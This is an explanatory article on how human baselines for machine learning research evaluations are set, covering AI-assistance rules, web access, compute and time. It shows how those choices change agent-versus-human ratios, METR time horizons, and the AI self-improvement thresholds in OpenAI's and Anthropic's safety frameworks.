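# AI assistance, internet access and compute for human baselines in machine learning research evaluations

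## What a human baseline is and which conditions must be set

A human baseline is the result people achieve on a task that evaluators also give to an AI system for comparison. In machine learning research evaluations, the tasks are parts of AI researchers' work, such as choosing training data for a language model or replicating a published paper's experiments. The people who attempt these tasks are called baseliners. The AI systems are agents, meaning language models with tools that let them write code, run experiments and act over many steps.

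AI companies measure this ability mainly because a model that does machine learning research well could help to build its own successor. In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents replicate published papers from scratch, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) warned that such models might drive innovation faster than people can understand its effects, leaving little time for risk assessment before release. The large developers have included the ability in their safety policies. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended especially strong security for models that could significantly accelerate or automate AI development, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes critical capability levels (thresholds that call for extra safeguards) for machine learning research. When Anthropic assessed this risk for its Mythos 5.1 model, it compared the model with the company's own researchers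 and engineers and judged it to be well below them.

### Why a score needs a person beside it

Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid, because the scores are nearly impossible to interpret on their own. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of seven research engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists how each task is scored. One task's score is the logarithm of the time a script needs to fine-tune a model. Another subtracts 1.5 from a model's prediction error and takes the logarithm. A reader who sees only that an agent scored 0.4 on the second of these tasks learns almost nothing about how well it did.

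The usual repair is to rescale. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, put a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best human attempt at 1:

normalised score = (agent's score − weak solution's score) ÷ (best human score − weak solution's score)

The baseliner's working conditions affect the agent's normalised score. Suppose the score is a prediction error, so lower is better, and the weak solution gets 5.0, the best baseliner 4.2 and the agent 4.4. The agent's normalised score is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If the same baseliner had worked with better tools and reached 4.0, the agent's normalised score would be 0.6 ÷ 1.0, or 0.6, even though its raw score was still 4.4.

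Evaluators can also use human effort as a common scale across tasks. One measure built on it is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before an agent's expected success rate falls below a given level. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that if an agent's human-equivalent horizon stayed the same from task to task, evaluators could predict its performance on a new task without first running it on that task.

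Human baselines are scarce and often weak. In a proposal for measuring how well agents optimise, METR (2026) says that most benchmarks of AI research ability report no human result, or only one taken at 8 or 40 hours. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 human baselines from across AI evaluation and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly.

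### The course of one attempt

A task typically has three parts: written instructions, starter resources such as code and data, and a scoring function that turns the finished work into a number. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance, but they published one that they had left out of the benchmark. It shows roughly what the tasks are like.

The task is to build a training set. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including cookie notices and spam, and must select 500 million. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is that model's error in predicting text it has not seen, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight. The equal weighting makes the selection harder because the pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin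 and only 12 million of Zulu.

In most trials, the baseliner first connects to a remote machine that holds the files and one or more GPUs, the processors that train neural networks. Starace and colleagues gave each participant one GPU. They kept the instructions as close as possible to the agents', but added some guidance on setting up the machine and on working hours. In one of Kwa and colleagues' task sets, baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents, and the organisers recorded screens and audio to prevent cheating.

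The participant then spends most of the hours trying something, waiting for the result and deciding what to try next. On the language task, a sensible first run gives each language an equal share of the token budget, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. Zulu has far too little text to fill its share, so its documents are repeated from the start. The score from this run is a reference point for judging later ideas, such as a filter that removes menus and spam. Every run uses some of the compute budget, which in TasteVal is 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

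In TasteVal, human and model participants describe each experiment in words instead of writing code, and the same coding agent implements everyone's experiments and reports the numbers. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to test the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. More often, baseliners have to both choose the experiments and code them.

At the end, the baseliner submits something the organisers can score. In the language task, this is a trained model. Participants see its score on a validation set while they work, but the final grade comes from a separate test set whose scores the organisers withhold. In PaperBench, the submission is a code repository. The organisers run it from scratch on a fresh machine and have a language model check the outcome against a long list of criteria. Agents' submissions go through the same process.

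The agent's attempt is similar, except that the agent works through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. PaperBench's basic scaffold supplied a command line, a way to run Python code, a web browser and a reader for long files, and it kept the model working until the model ended the attempt or time ran out. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so evaluators need to fit the scaffold to the model before the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try the model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix spurious failures before they run the test tasks.

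### The four conditions

Instructions and grading are fairly easy to keep the same for people and agents. AI assistants, web access, compute and time are harder to equalize, because people and agents differ by nature in what they need and can do.

An agent is itself an AI model, so it has AI capabilities at every step, whereas a person has them only if the organiser allows an AI assistant. The organiser can forbid assistants, allow them, or allow them for only some of the work. In TasteVal, everyone has the coding agent, but baseliners may not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

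An agent has much of the public documentation stored in its weights (the numbers fixed by training), while a person has to look it up. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding. Cutting off the web would therefore test memory as well as research skill. With web access, however, baseliners may find the answer online. PaperBench lets people and agents browse, but for each paper it blacklists the original authors' code and any other online replication.

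Compute is harder to equalise than it looks. A training run takes as long for a person as for an agent on the same hardware, but an agent types faster and can have the next experiment ready sooner. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor used for one hour, but a study must still define which hours count. Jaffe and Sherburn count only the time when the GPU is busy, so a baseliner in their trial can spend an afternoon thinking without using any of the compute budget, whereas a rule that counted rented hours would count that afternoon against it.

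The most awkward differences between people and agents concern time. An agent can work through the night and be rerun cheaply, while a person needs sleep and is paid by the hour. Jaffe and Sherburn put their baseliners' pay at $119 an hour and the GPU at $2.50. Cost also affects the number of attempts. METR runs an agent six times on each task, whereas Starace and colleagues collected three human attempts per paper, and Jaffe and Sherburn collected at least two per task.

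An organiser must also decide whether to measure wall-clock time, which is all the time between start and finish, including nights, or labour time, which is the hours a person actively works. The distinction is less clear when experiments run unattended. PaperBench participants worked part-time over up to four weeks and recorded their hours on timesheets, including any hours when a machine ran experiments overnight.

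A human baseline can limit the time baseliners have or measure how long they take. Kwa and colleagues used trials of both designs. Some trials measured how long baseliners took as they aimed for a target score, with bonuses for speed. Others gave them eight hours to score as high as they could. The other three conditions affect the results of both designs. For example, a helpful tool shortens the time taken in the first and raises the score in the second.

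A reader cannot work out these conditions from the final number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, requires evaluators to describe what resources the human participants had and to report any differences between the humans' test and the AI's. This requirement is not specific to chemistry or biology.

### Autocomplete, chat assistants and coding agents

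The term "AI assistant" covers products that do very different amounts of the work. A coding autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types, but the programmer still decides what the program should do and accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and writes longer passages of code on request. A basic chat assistant has no access to the task machine, so the person has to copy the code over, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

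An autonomous coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes an instruction in ordinary language, then edits files, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again without human input. Like the system under test, it consists of a model and a scaffold, and sometimes both systems use the same model. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) allowed human participants to use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and compared their attempts with those of an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8.

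A rule written for one AI product can fail when applied to another. PaperBench allowed participants to use AI assistants, and named ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot as examples. An organiser who copied that permission into a trial today would also be allowing coding agents that can attempt much of a replication unattended. Bans have the same weakness, since participants who are barred from chat assistants but allowed search engines will now find AI-written answers above the search results, which brings the rules on AI help and web access into conflict. Listing product names does not help much either, because products change. GitHub Copilot began as an autocomplete tool and has since acquired chat and agent modes.

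Jaffe and Sherburn allowed AI assistance with coding but not with research judgement. A rule based on the kind of work should stay useful longer than a list of products, but it has to be enforced. They had two further language models check what passed between the participant and the coding agent. One rejected any description so vague that the coding agent would have had to make research decisions itself. The other sent back reports that contained suggestions or interpretations. Few organisers could monitor a baseliner's own laptop this closely.

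The rule on AI help affects what a comparison between people and agents means. An unaided baseline, which people produce without AI assistants but perhaps with web search, represents human skill. An assisted baseline, for which people may use AI in some or all of the work, represents what METR calls hybrid work, done by a person and an agent together. Assisted baselines may be more realistic, since researchers now use these tools in their ordinary work, but an evaluator may also need to know how much of the result came from the person.

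## What the comparison measures under each rule on AI help

Suppose an organiser runs one task under three conditions, with the same GPU, hours, instructions and grading in each. Researchers without AI assistants average a score of H, comparable researchers with an assistant average HA, and the agent working alone averages A. An organiser who forbids assistants measures only H and A, and one who allows them measures only HA and A. Both could report how the agent did "against human experts", but the first would be comparing it with unassisted researchers and the second with researchers who had an AI assistant.

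### Three ratios on one task

A/H shows whether the agent can replace a researcher who works without AI. A/HA shows whether a person still adds anything to present practice. If it is below 1, the person and the assistant together beat the agent alone, so removing the person would lower the result. HA/H is the uplift, meaning the gain that people get from the assistant. Because HA cancels, the three ratios obey an identity:

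A/H = (A/HA) × (HA/H)

Take H = 40, HA = 60 and A = 50, on a scale where zero means no improvement over a weak starting solution.

| Ratio | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A/H | Whether the agent can replace an unaided researcher | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |
| A/HA | Whether a person still adds anything to present practice | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| HA/H | How much the assistant helps people | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |

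The agent beat the humans by 25% when assistants were forbidden and trailed them by 17% when assistants were allowed. Neither organiser made a mistake. The agent did exactly the same work both times, so the whole difference comes from the uplift of 1.5 that the assistants gave the humans.

An evaluator who knows two of the ratios can also use the identity to calculate the third, but only if all the numbers come from the same tasks and similar people. Suppose the assisted group were 10% more skilled, so that HA came out at 66. The measured uplift would be 1.65 and A/HA would be 0.76. Their product would still be 1.25, so checking it would not reveal the error. Evaluators usually guard against this by assigning people to the two conditions at random.

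*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development. One of them uses randomised trials in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams attempt the same tasks. The organisers would report each group's absolute performance as well as the gaps between groups. They would also fix in advance how people and AI may interact, because that affects what a win for the mixed teams means. Such a win shows that human oversight still improves the output if the person mostly supervises the AI's work, but it shows nothing about oversight if the two mostly work in parallel on separate parts.

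Many real trials, including Jaffe and Sherburn's, allow AI help with only part of the work, so they fall between H and HA.

The ratios also need a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 100 points to every score in the example would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the agent's lead over unaided people from 25% to 7%. Where scores are logarithms, as some of RE-Bench's are, an evaluator can subtract instead of dividing, using A − H = (A − HA) + (HA − H), which here is 10 = −10 + 20. Where the measure is time, less is better, so each ratio has to be inverted. When an evaluator averages over several tasks, the identity holds for geometric means of the ratios but generally fails for ordinary averages. For example, if a second task has H = 40, HA = 40 and A = 20, the ordinary average of A/H over the two tasks is 0.875, but the averages of the other two ratios multiply to 0.83.

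### The effect on trends

The rule on AI help changes the size of the agent's lead over humans on a single task. It can also change how fast AI appears to be improving over several years, because the assistants available to the humans improve too.

The effect is clearest in time horizons, which grow more slowly when measured against people whose AI assistants are also improving. Suppose that at first an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an unaided person 2 hours, and assistants do not yet speed anyone up. Its horizon is 2 hours against either baseline. Later, the newest agent has a 50% chance on tasks that take an unaided person 16 hours, but assistants now make people four times as fast on every task, so the same tasks take an assisted person 4 hours. The horizon has grown from 2 to 16 hours measured against unaided people, but only from 2 to 4 hours against assisted people.

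If these changes took two years, the unaided horizon doubled every 8 months and the assisted horizon doubled once in 24 months. Extending each trend for another two years gives an unaided horizon of 128 hours and an assisted horizon of 8 hours. The forecasts are consistent if the speed-up quadruples again, but a reader who saw only the assisted series could easily conclude that progress was slow. An assisted horizon can even shrink while agents improve. If the unaided horizon next doubled to 32 hours while the speed-up rose from fourfold to tenfold, the assisted horizon would drop from 4 hours to 3.2.

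The worst case is a series that changes baseline partway through without anyone recording it. If an evaluator timed people on short tasks before AI assistants were much use, then added long tasks timed with assistants allowed, the times for the long tasks will be too short by the standard of the older ones. The latest agents' time horizons will then be too low.

These figures assume that the assistant speeds up every task by the same factor. Evaluators usually find a horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. Dividing every length by four shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape, so the evaluator can divide the original horizon by four to get the new one.

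A real assistant is unlikely to speed up every task equally, because a person can delegate the tasks it can do and gets much less help from it on the others. If the speed-up is eightfold on tasks the model can complete and 1.25-fold on tasks it cannot, a 12-hour task of the first kind takes an assisted person 1.5 hours, and a 20-hour task of the second kind takes 16. If the other tasks split in the same way, few or none will have assisted times between 1.5 and 16 hours, and the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere in that gap.

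AI help can also change which tasks take longest, because it speeds up some more than others. It might cut a routine coding task from ten hours to one but leave an awkward debugging task at three, making the coding task the shorter of the two. An evaluator therefore cannot convert old unaided times into assisted ones by dividing them all by an average speed-up, and needs to measure the assisted time for each task.

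### When the assistant is the model under test

Another problem is that the agent's ability becomes part of the standard it is judged against if the baseliners use the model being tested, as they did in AppSci-Bench. A baseliner can always submit the model's work unchanged, which should score about A, and one who uses the model well will change its work only where they can improve it. HA should therefore rarely fall below A, and A/HA should rarely exceed 1, however strong the model becomes.

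The table below shows four hypothetical models of increasing strength. In every row, unaided people score 40 and the AI assistant is the model under test.

| A | HA | A/H | A/HA | Share of the assisted result lost without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 50 | 60 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 100 | 104 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 200 | 204 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 2% |

The agent's score doubles between the third and fourth models, but A/HA moves only from 0.96 to 0.98, so it is a poor measure of how capable the agent has become. Describing the third model as performing at "96% of human level" would be badly misleading, because nearly all of that human level comes from the model itself. The final column, 1 − A/HA, shows how much of the result would be lost if the person left, which a company may want to know when deciding how to staff a project.

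Time-based baselines have the same problem. Once the model can do a task alone, an assisted person spends the time writing the request, waiting and checking the result. A task that takes an unaided researcher 32 hours might take an assisted one 30 minutes, and the agent's success on it would count as success on a half-hour task.

In practice, A/HA can still rise above 1. People do not always use the model well. They may overrule a good choice, accept a false claim of success, or break the task into pieces so small that the model lacks the context to work toward the overall goal. In a timed trial, the agent also benefits from its greater speed. It may have a scaffold tuned to the test, while the baseliner has an ordinary commercial product and little practice with it. With only a few attempts per task, luck alone could produce a ratio slightly above 1.

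A result of that kind shows that these people, with this product and this much practice, did worse than the model running alone, not that researchers have nothing to contribute. To narrow down the cause, an organiser could also run the model unattended in the baseliners' own product, with the same time limit and compute. If the model still beats the assisted people, the likely explanation is how they used it. If its lead disappears, its original scaffold was probably responsible for the lead.

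Giving baseliners an older or weaker model avoids most of the circularity, because they can no longer reach A just by handing in the assistant's work. A/HA above 1 is then more interesting, since it can mean that the new agent alone outperforms people assisted by the older or weaker model. This helps less when the two models are closer in ability.

### A fixed unaided baseline or a current assisted one

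The best argument for an unaided baseline is that an evaluator can collect it once and compare every later agent with it. A rise in A/H on the same tasks then comes from the agents (or from better scaffolds and more compute), not from changes in the people's tools. An unaided baseline is also far cheaper. Chan and colleagues note that where a human expert baseline already exists, comparing it with an AI-only result costs very little extra. Keeping an assisted baseline current requires fresh recruits every time the assistants improve noticeably, which in 2026 means every few months. An unaided baseline also avoids the circularity just described.

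Keeping the human baseline fixed is hard, though. Chan and colleagues point out that human performance is less reproducible than AI performance because participants differ in skill, which makes trials from different years hard to compare. A researcher who has spent two years delegating code to an agent may also be slower without one than they would have been in 2022, so banning AI help today does not recreate the unaided researcher of the past. An evaluator who wants a fixed baseline should keep the old results on the old tasks instead of repeating the trial. That works only until agents reach the maximum score or the tasks leak into training data, after which the evaluator needs new tasks and new participants.

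One argument for allowing current AI tools is that many people now work with them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and Google's figure that AI generates half of its new code. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday measures activity, not results, so this does not mean that the researchers had become about four times as productive, but it does suggest that few frontier researchers now work without AI help. This matters to a manager who wants to know whether an agent could take over a project from the people who run it today, because an agent that beats unaided people by 25% may still be a bad replacement for people who work with AI.

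Testing the mixed team also matters for safety, because an evaluator who tests only agents and unaided people will miss what the two can do together. In the worked example, the person with the assistant achieves the strongest result, 60. If the concern is that AI will speed up AI research, that can happen well before any agent can work alone.

These arguments do not really conflict, because they concern different ratios. An assisted baseline more realistically reflects how researchers work, so it is the right comparison for deciding whether people are still worth having on the task. But the assistance is a drawback when measuring an agent's ability, because it puts AI ability on both sides of the comparison.

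Evaluators can remedy this by reporting both. Some people who follow time horizons closely have proposed publishing, next to the ordinary horizon, a "centaur" horizon, named after the chess term for a human playing with a computer. The ordinary horizon would measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs alone, and the centaur horizon by the time a similarly skilled person needs with the best available language model. If the model speeds people up by about the same factor on every task, dividing the ordinary horizon by the centaur horizon gives that factor. In the earlier trend example, publishing both the 16-hour and 4-hour figures would have shown readers how much agents had improved and how much they sped up people's work.

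The drawback of this proposal is that it roughly doubles the initial cost of expert labour and then requires the assisted half to be repeated regularly. Chan and colleagues rate their three-way trials as only moderately feasible for similar reasons, and suggest researchers' own reports of their productivity as a lighter but less objective substitute. A sensible way to save money would be to collect unaided results on every task and assisted results on a smaller sample that covers different kinds of work, since the gap depends on the task. Chan and colleagues expect ambiguous, long projects to favour collaboration, and well-defined work that can run in parallel to favour agents alone.

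### Reference periods in the companies' safety frameworks

The choice of baseline matters in practice for AI companies' safety frameworks, where crossing a threshold triggers extra precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined thresholds for AI research by comparison with a stated past period, which commits them to some kind of fixed baseline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold, which requires stronger security, if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in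 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The High threshold is therefore about uplift. It compares people who have the new model with the same people as they worked in 2024, so it can be met without an agent replacing anyone. The 2024 baseline is best understood as fixed and lightly assisted, not quite H, because chat assistants and coding autocomplete were already in wide use that year. A trial that bans all AI sets a slightly lower bar than OpenAI's wording implies, and one that allows 2026 coding agents sets a much higher bar.

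The wording of the Critical threshold is looser. It does not specify what tools the human has when OpenAI judges whether an agent is "superhuman", and in the worked example an agent that scores 50 is superhuman if the human score is 40 but not if it is 60. The pace test is more specific because it uses 2024 as its reference year. If AI had already made progress in 2024 10% faster, five times that year's pace would be 5.5 times the unaided pace. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, and no figure for "several months". The critique recommends halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That threshold is easier to measure, but it also depends on the rule on AI help,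 because two months of unaided work would take about two weeks with a uniform fourfold speed-up.

These definitions may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November it was still using the High threshold for self-improvement to make decisions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to meet that threshold.

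The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 also sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that AI capabilities as a whole advance at double the baseline rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions to the research.

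Anthropic's earlier wording, in version 3.0 (February 2026), was about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its change log that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress. The current text replaces the dates with a condition, the absence of significant AI contributions, which is much closer to a truly unaided baseline than OpenAI's 2024 baseline is. But nobody can observe that condition any longer at a company where AI does much of the work, so the baseline rate has to come from old records and judgement.

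Task-level baselines can prove only a limited amount about these thresholds, because productivity and the rate of progress can rise by different amounts. A footnote in Anthropic's policy explains that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In its example, a baseline year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. An uplift of 2 on benchmark tasks could fall far short of this, for instance if researchers spend most of the time they save waiting for GPUs.

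Anthropic's substitution route is harder to match to a ratio. If "substitute" means doing what the staff would do without AI, the ratio is A/H. If it means that the company could lose its researchers and carry on as before, the models have to match what people and models now produce together, so the ratio is A/HA. The second reading seems closer to ordinary usage, and it is stricter whenever AI assistants help the researchers.

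OpenAI and Anthropic specify tools more exactly in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons than in their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks what a team could do without rare specialists, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the AI research thresholds had a similar clause, evaluators would know which assistants a baseliner may use.

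### What a study has to disclose

Until such a clause exists, readers depend on each study to describe its own baseline. Wei and colleagues have the most systematic proposal for doing so. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for designing, executing and reporting human baselines, which they condensed into a checklist. Researchers can use the checklist to plan a baseline or write one up, and Wei and colleagues used it to identify the weaknesses in rigour and documentation mentioned earlier. They are particularly concerned about claims of "super-human" performance, which developers often base on such baselines.

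Documentation deserves as much attention as rigour, because even a carefully run trial is hard to interpret if readers cannot tell whether its figure is H or HA. Stating only that participants "could use AI tools" helps little, because the value of HA depends on the product, the model behind it, the date, how practised the participants were, and whether the assistant was also the model under test.

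Other reporting details can also distort the ratios. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires evaluators to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for a brief justification if evaluators summarise the human results with a statistic other than the mean or the one they use for the model. Suppose three unaided baseliners score 25, 35 and 60. Their mean is 40, as in the worked example, and an agent that averages 50 scores 25% higher. The same agent scores 17% below the best of the three, the same gap as against people with assistants.

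## Human trials that banned AI tools but allowed the web

Most of the human baselines behind METR's time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, come from people who could search the web but not use AI tools. They worked on HCAST, a suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person from a minute to 30 hours.

### The rules for baseliners

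METR asked HCAST baseliners to connect to its server and use whatever tools suited that set-up. They could attach their own code editor, such as VS Code or PyCharm, and use its extensions, including linters (programs that flag likely mistakes in code). They could not use GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or any other AI tool. METR also excluded Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to mathematical questions, and any online service that required sign-up. Its general rule for software it had not listed was that "tools that solve the task for you are not fine".

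Baseliners could always search the web, including sites such as Stack Overflow, even when the task instructions forbade internet use. METR classified tools by product: "Google does not count as an AI tool, ChatGPT does."

Kwa and colleagues calculated the first time horizons from over 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were on HCAST or RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those succeeded. The other 249 were on single-step tasks lasting seconds, which METR's own staff did in a web app that could time them precisely. The researchers had no human attempt to use for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the time.

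Outside contractors working in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity did the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100.

### From human times to a time horizon

To turn these attempts into a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues first set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, leaving out failed attempts. For three successful attempts of one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.33. Human times on a task tend to include a few very long ones, which raise the ordinary mean, and the geometric mean predicted the models' performance better.

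They then ran each agent about eight times per task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Where an HCAST task had a graded score, success meant reaching the target that the baseliners had aimed for. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

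The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p, with a formula set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

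The ban on AI tools affects an HCAST task only through t, the human time. Shorter times would lower h even if the agents' successes and failures stayed the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the approach to a different set of machine learning tasks. It warns that its human baseline is not directly comparable with METR's, partly because its baseline assumes a median AI researcher working without AI help, while some of METR's baseliners had such help.

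It is hard to predict how much AI assistants would shorten t, partly because the tool rule also affects who finishes. An assistant would speed up people who would have succeeded anyway, but it might also help some people finish who would have given up. Their times would probably be slow, and including them in the average would make t fall by less than it would from the speed-up alone.

### Where the rules differed on purpose

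METR says its human baseliners "generally" had the same instructions and affordances as the agents, meaning that both could do the same things on the task machine. On HCAST, METR made two deliberate exceptions. It barred people from using AI tools so that their times would measure human work, and it applied any ban on internet use in the task text only to the agents.

RE-Bench is a different kind of exception because its baseliners had AI tools. Kwa and colleagues set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. AI help therefore could not shorten the task length, but it could raise the pass mark, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may be biased upwards. With a higher pass mark, agents succeed less often on eight-hour tasks, which lowers their time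 horizons somewhat.

METR's published horizons are therefore based mostly on people working without AI tools, except on some of the longest tasks. RE-Bench supplied only seven of the original 170 tasks, but the original suite had just 14 tasks of eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger suite of 228. So people with AI tools set the pass mark for about half of the longest tasks in the first version.

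### The case for letting people search

METR wants its human completion times to represent someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has the right professional background but does not know the particular project. Language models have far more of that background in memory than any contractor does. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors and models real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors often did not know the tools and techniques involved, and had to ask what bootstrapping was (a statistical method based on resampling data). The models consistently had this knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

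Without the web, a contractor could fail a task for lack of a fact that a working professional would quickly look up. Some tasks would also make no sense offline, such as an HCAST group that asks for simple facts from Wikipedia.

Search does not fully remove the handicap, however, because the time spent searching still counts. Recall took up over a quarter of the time in the recordings, so a task with a recorded length of four hours includes about an hour of recall. Someone who remembered everything would need about three hours, and an agent's horizon measured against such people would be about a quarter shorter.

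Knowing the project matters much more than this, and a web search can't supply that knowledge. On the repository issues, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten Python files, for example, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. The models failed that issue in all 30 runs. Across the issues, the models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

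The main objection to open web access is that a search can turn up the solution. One of the longer kinds of HCAST task is fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and public discussions often explain how to fix bugs in public software. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models do not train on them. This also makes a complete solution harder to find online, but METR cannot hide an old bug report or a tutorial on the same technique. Blocking particular websites, as PaperBench did, works only if the organisers know which sites contain the answers.

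When a baseliner finds a ready-made fix online, the recorded time drops and the agents' time horizons come out too low. Banning the web would lengthen the recorded times, cause more failures and make the horizons too high. The agents may also have seen the same fix in training, so hiding it only from people would not make the test fair. Open access seems better for timing a professional at work, provided the organiser checks how often people found an answer instead of working it out. METR could check this for HCAST because it recorded its baseliners' screens.

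### AI answers inside search engines

METR's distinction between Google and ChatGPT was easy to follow until 2024, when Google began placing AI-written summaries above many of its search results. Google has since added an AI mode that takes follow-up questions. The literal wording of METR's rule allows baseliners to use both features, but the general test is whether a tool solves the task for them, and that depends on what they type.

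A baseliner who searches for the syntax of a port-forwarding command and reads it in a summary has only avoided opening a documentation page. But typing in a description of the task and getting back a working function is what the ban on ChatGPT was meant to prevent. METR's wording applies equally to both uses because they involve the same product.

The first use, unlike the second, also has a limit on how much it could shorten human times. If AI summaries eliminated all the time that people spend on recall, human times and horizons would fall by roughly a quarter. The real saving would be smaller because people still have to write the query and read the answer.

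An organiser who wants to keep the original rule could provide a search engine with its AI answers switched off, or allow any page that existed before the search but no text generated in response to it. Many existing pages now contain AI-written text too, but that text was not produced for the task.

Published rules for this problem are hard to find. *WeirdML Time Horizons* avoids it because a language model estimated the human times, so no baseliner had to search for anything. In a recent pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant one of two AI models, assigned at random. This design measures how much more one model helps people than the other, so unaided baselines still need a rule. A stricter ban might also deter recruits. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*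 that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

### How far the conventions move the result

Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors wrote an account of its limits for METR. The author estimates that different conventions for human times could make a difference of more than a factor of 1.25. Using top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would lower the horizons because they would be faster than METR's contractors. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. Average times would also rise if a failed attempt counted as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. The author considers these choices reasonable judgement calls and thinks consistency mattered most.

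Those examples don't include the rule on AI tools, which could easily matter more. Even a speed-up of 1.5 times on every task would cut every horizon by a third.

The treatment of failures has drawn the most criticism. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions the human times partly because METR let baseliners drop tasks when they were not making progress, and effectively cut most of them off at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues agree that counting only successes makes long tasks look shorter than they are. They also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying people to spend up to eight. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

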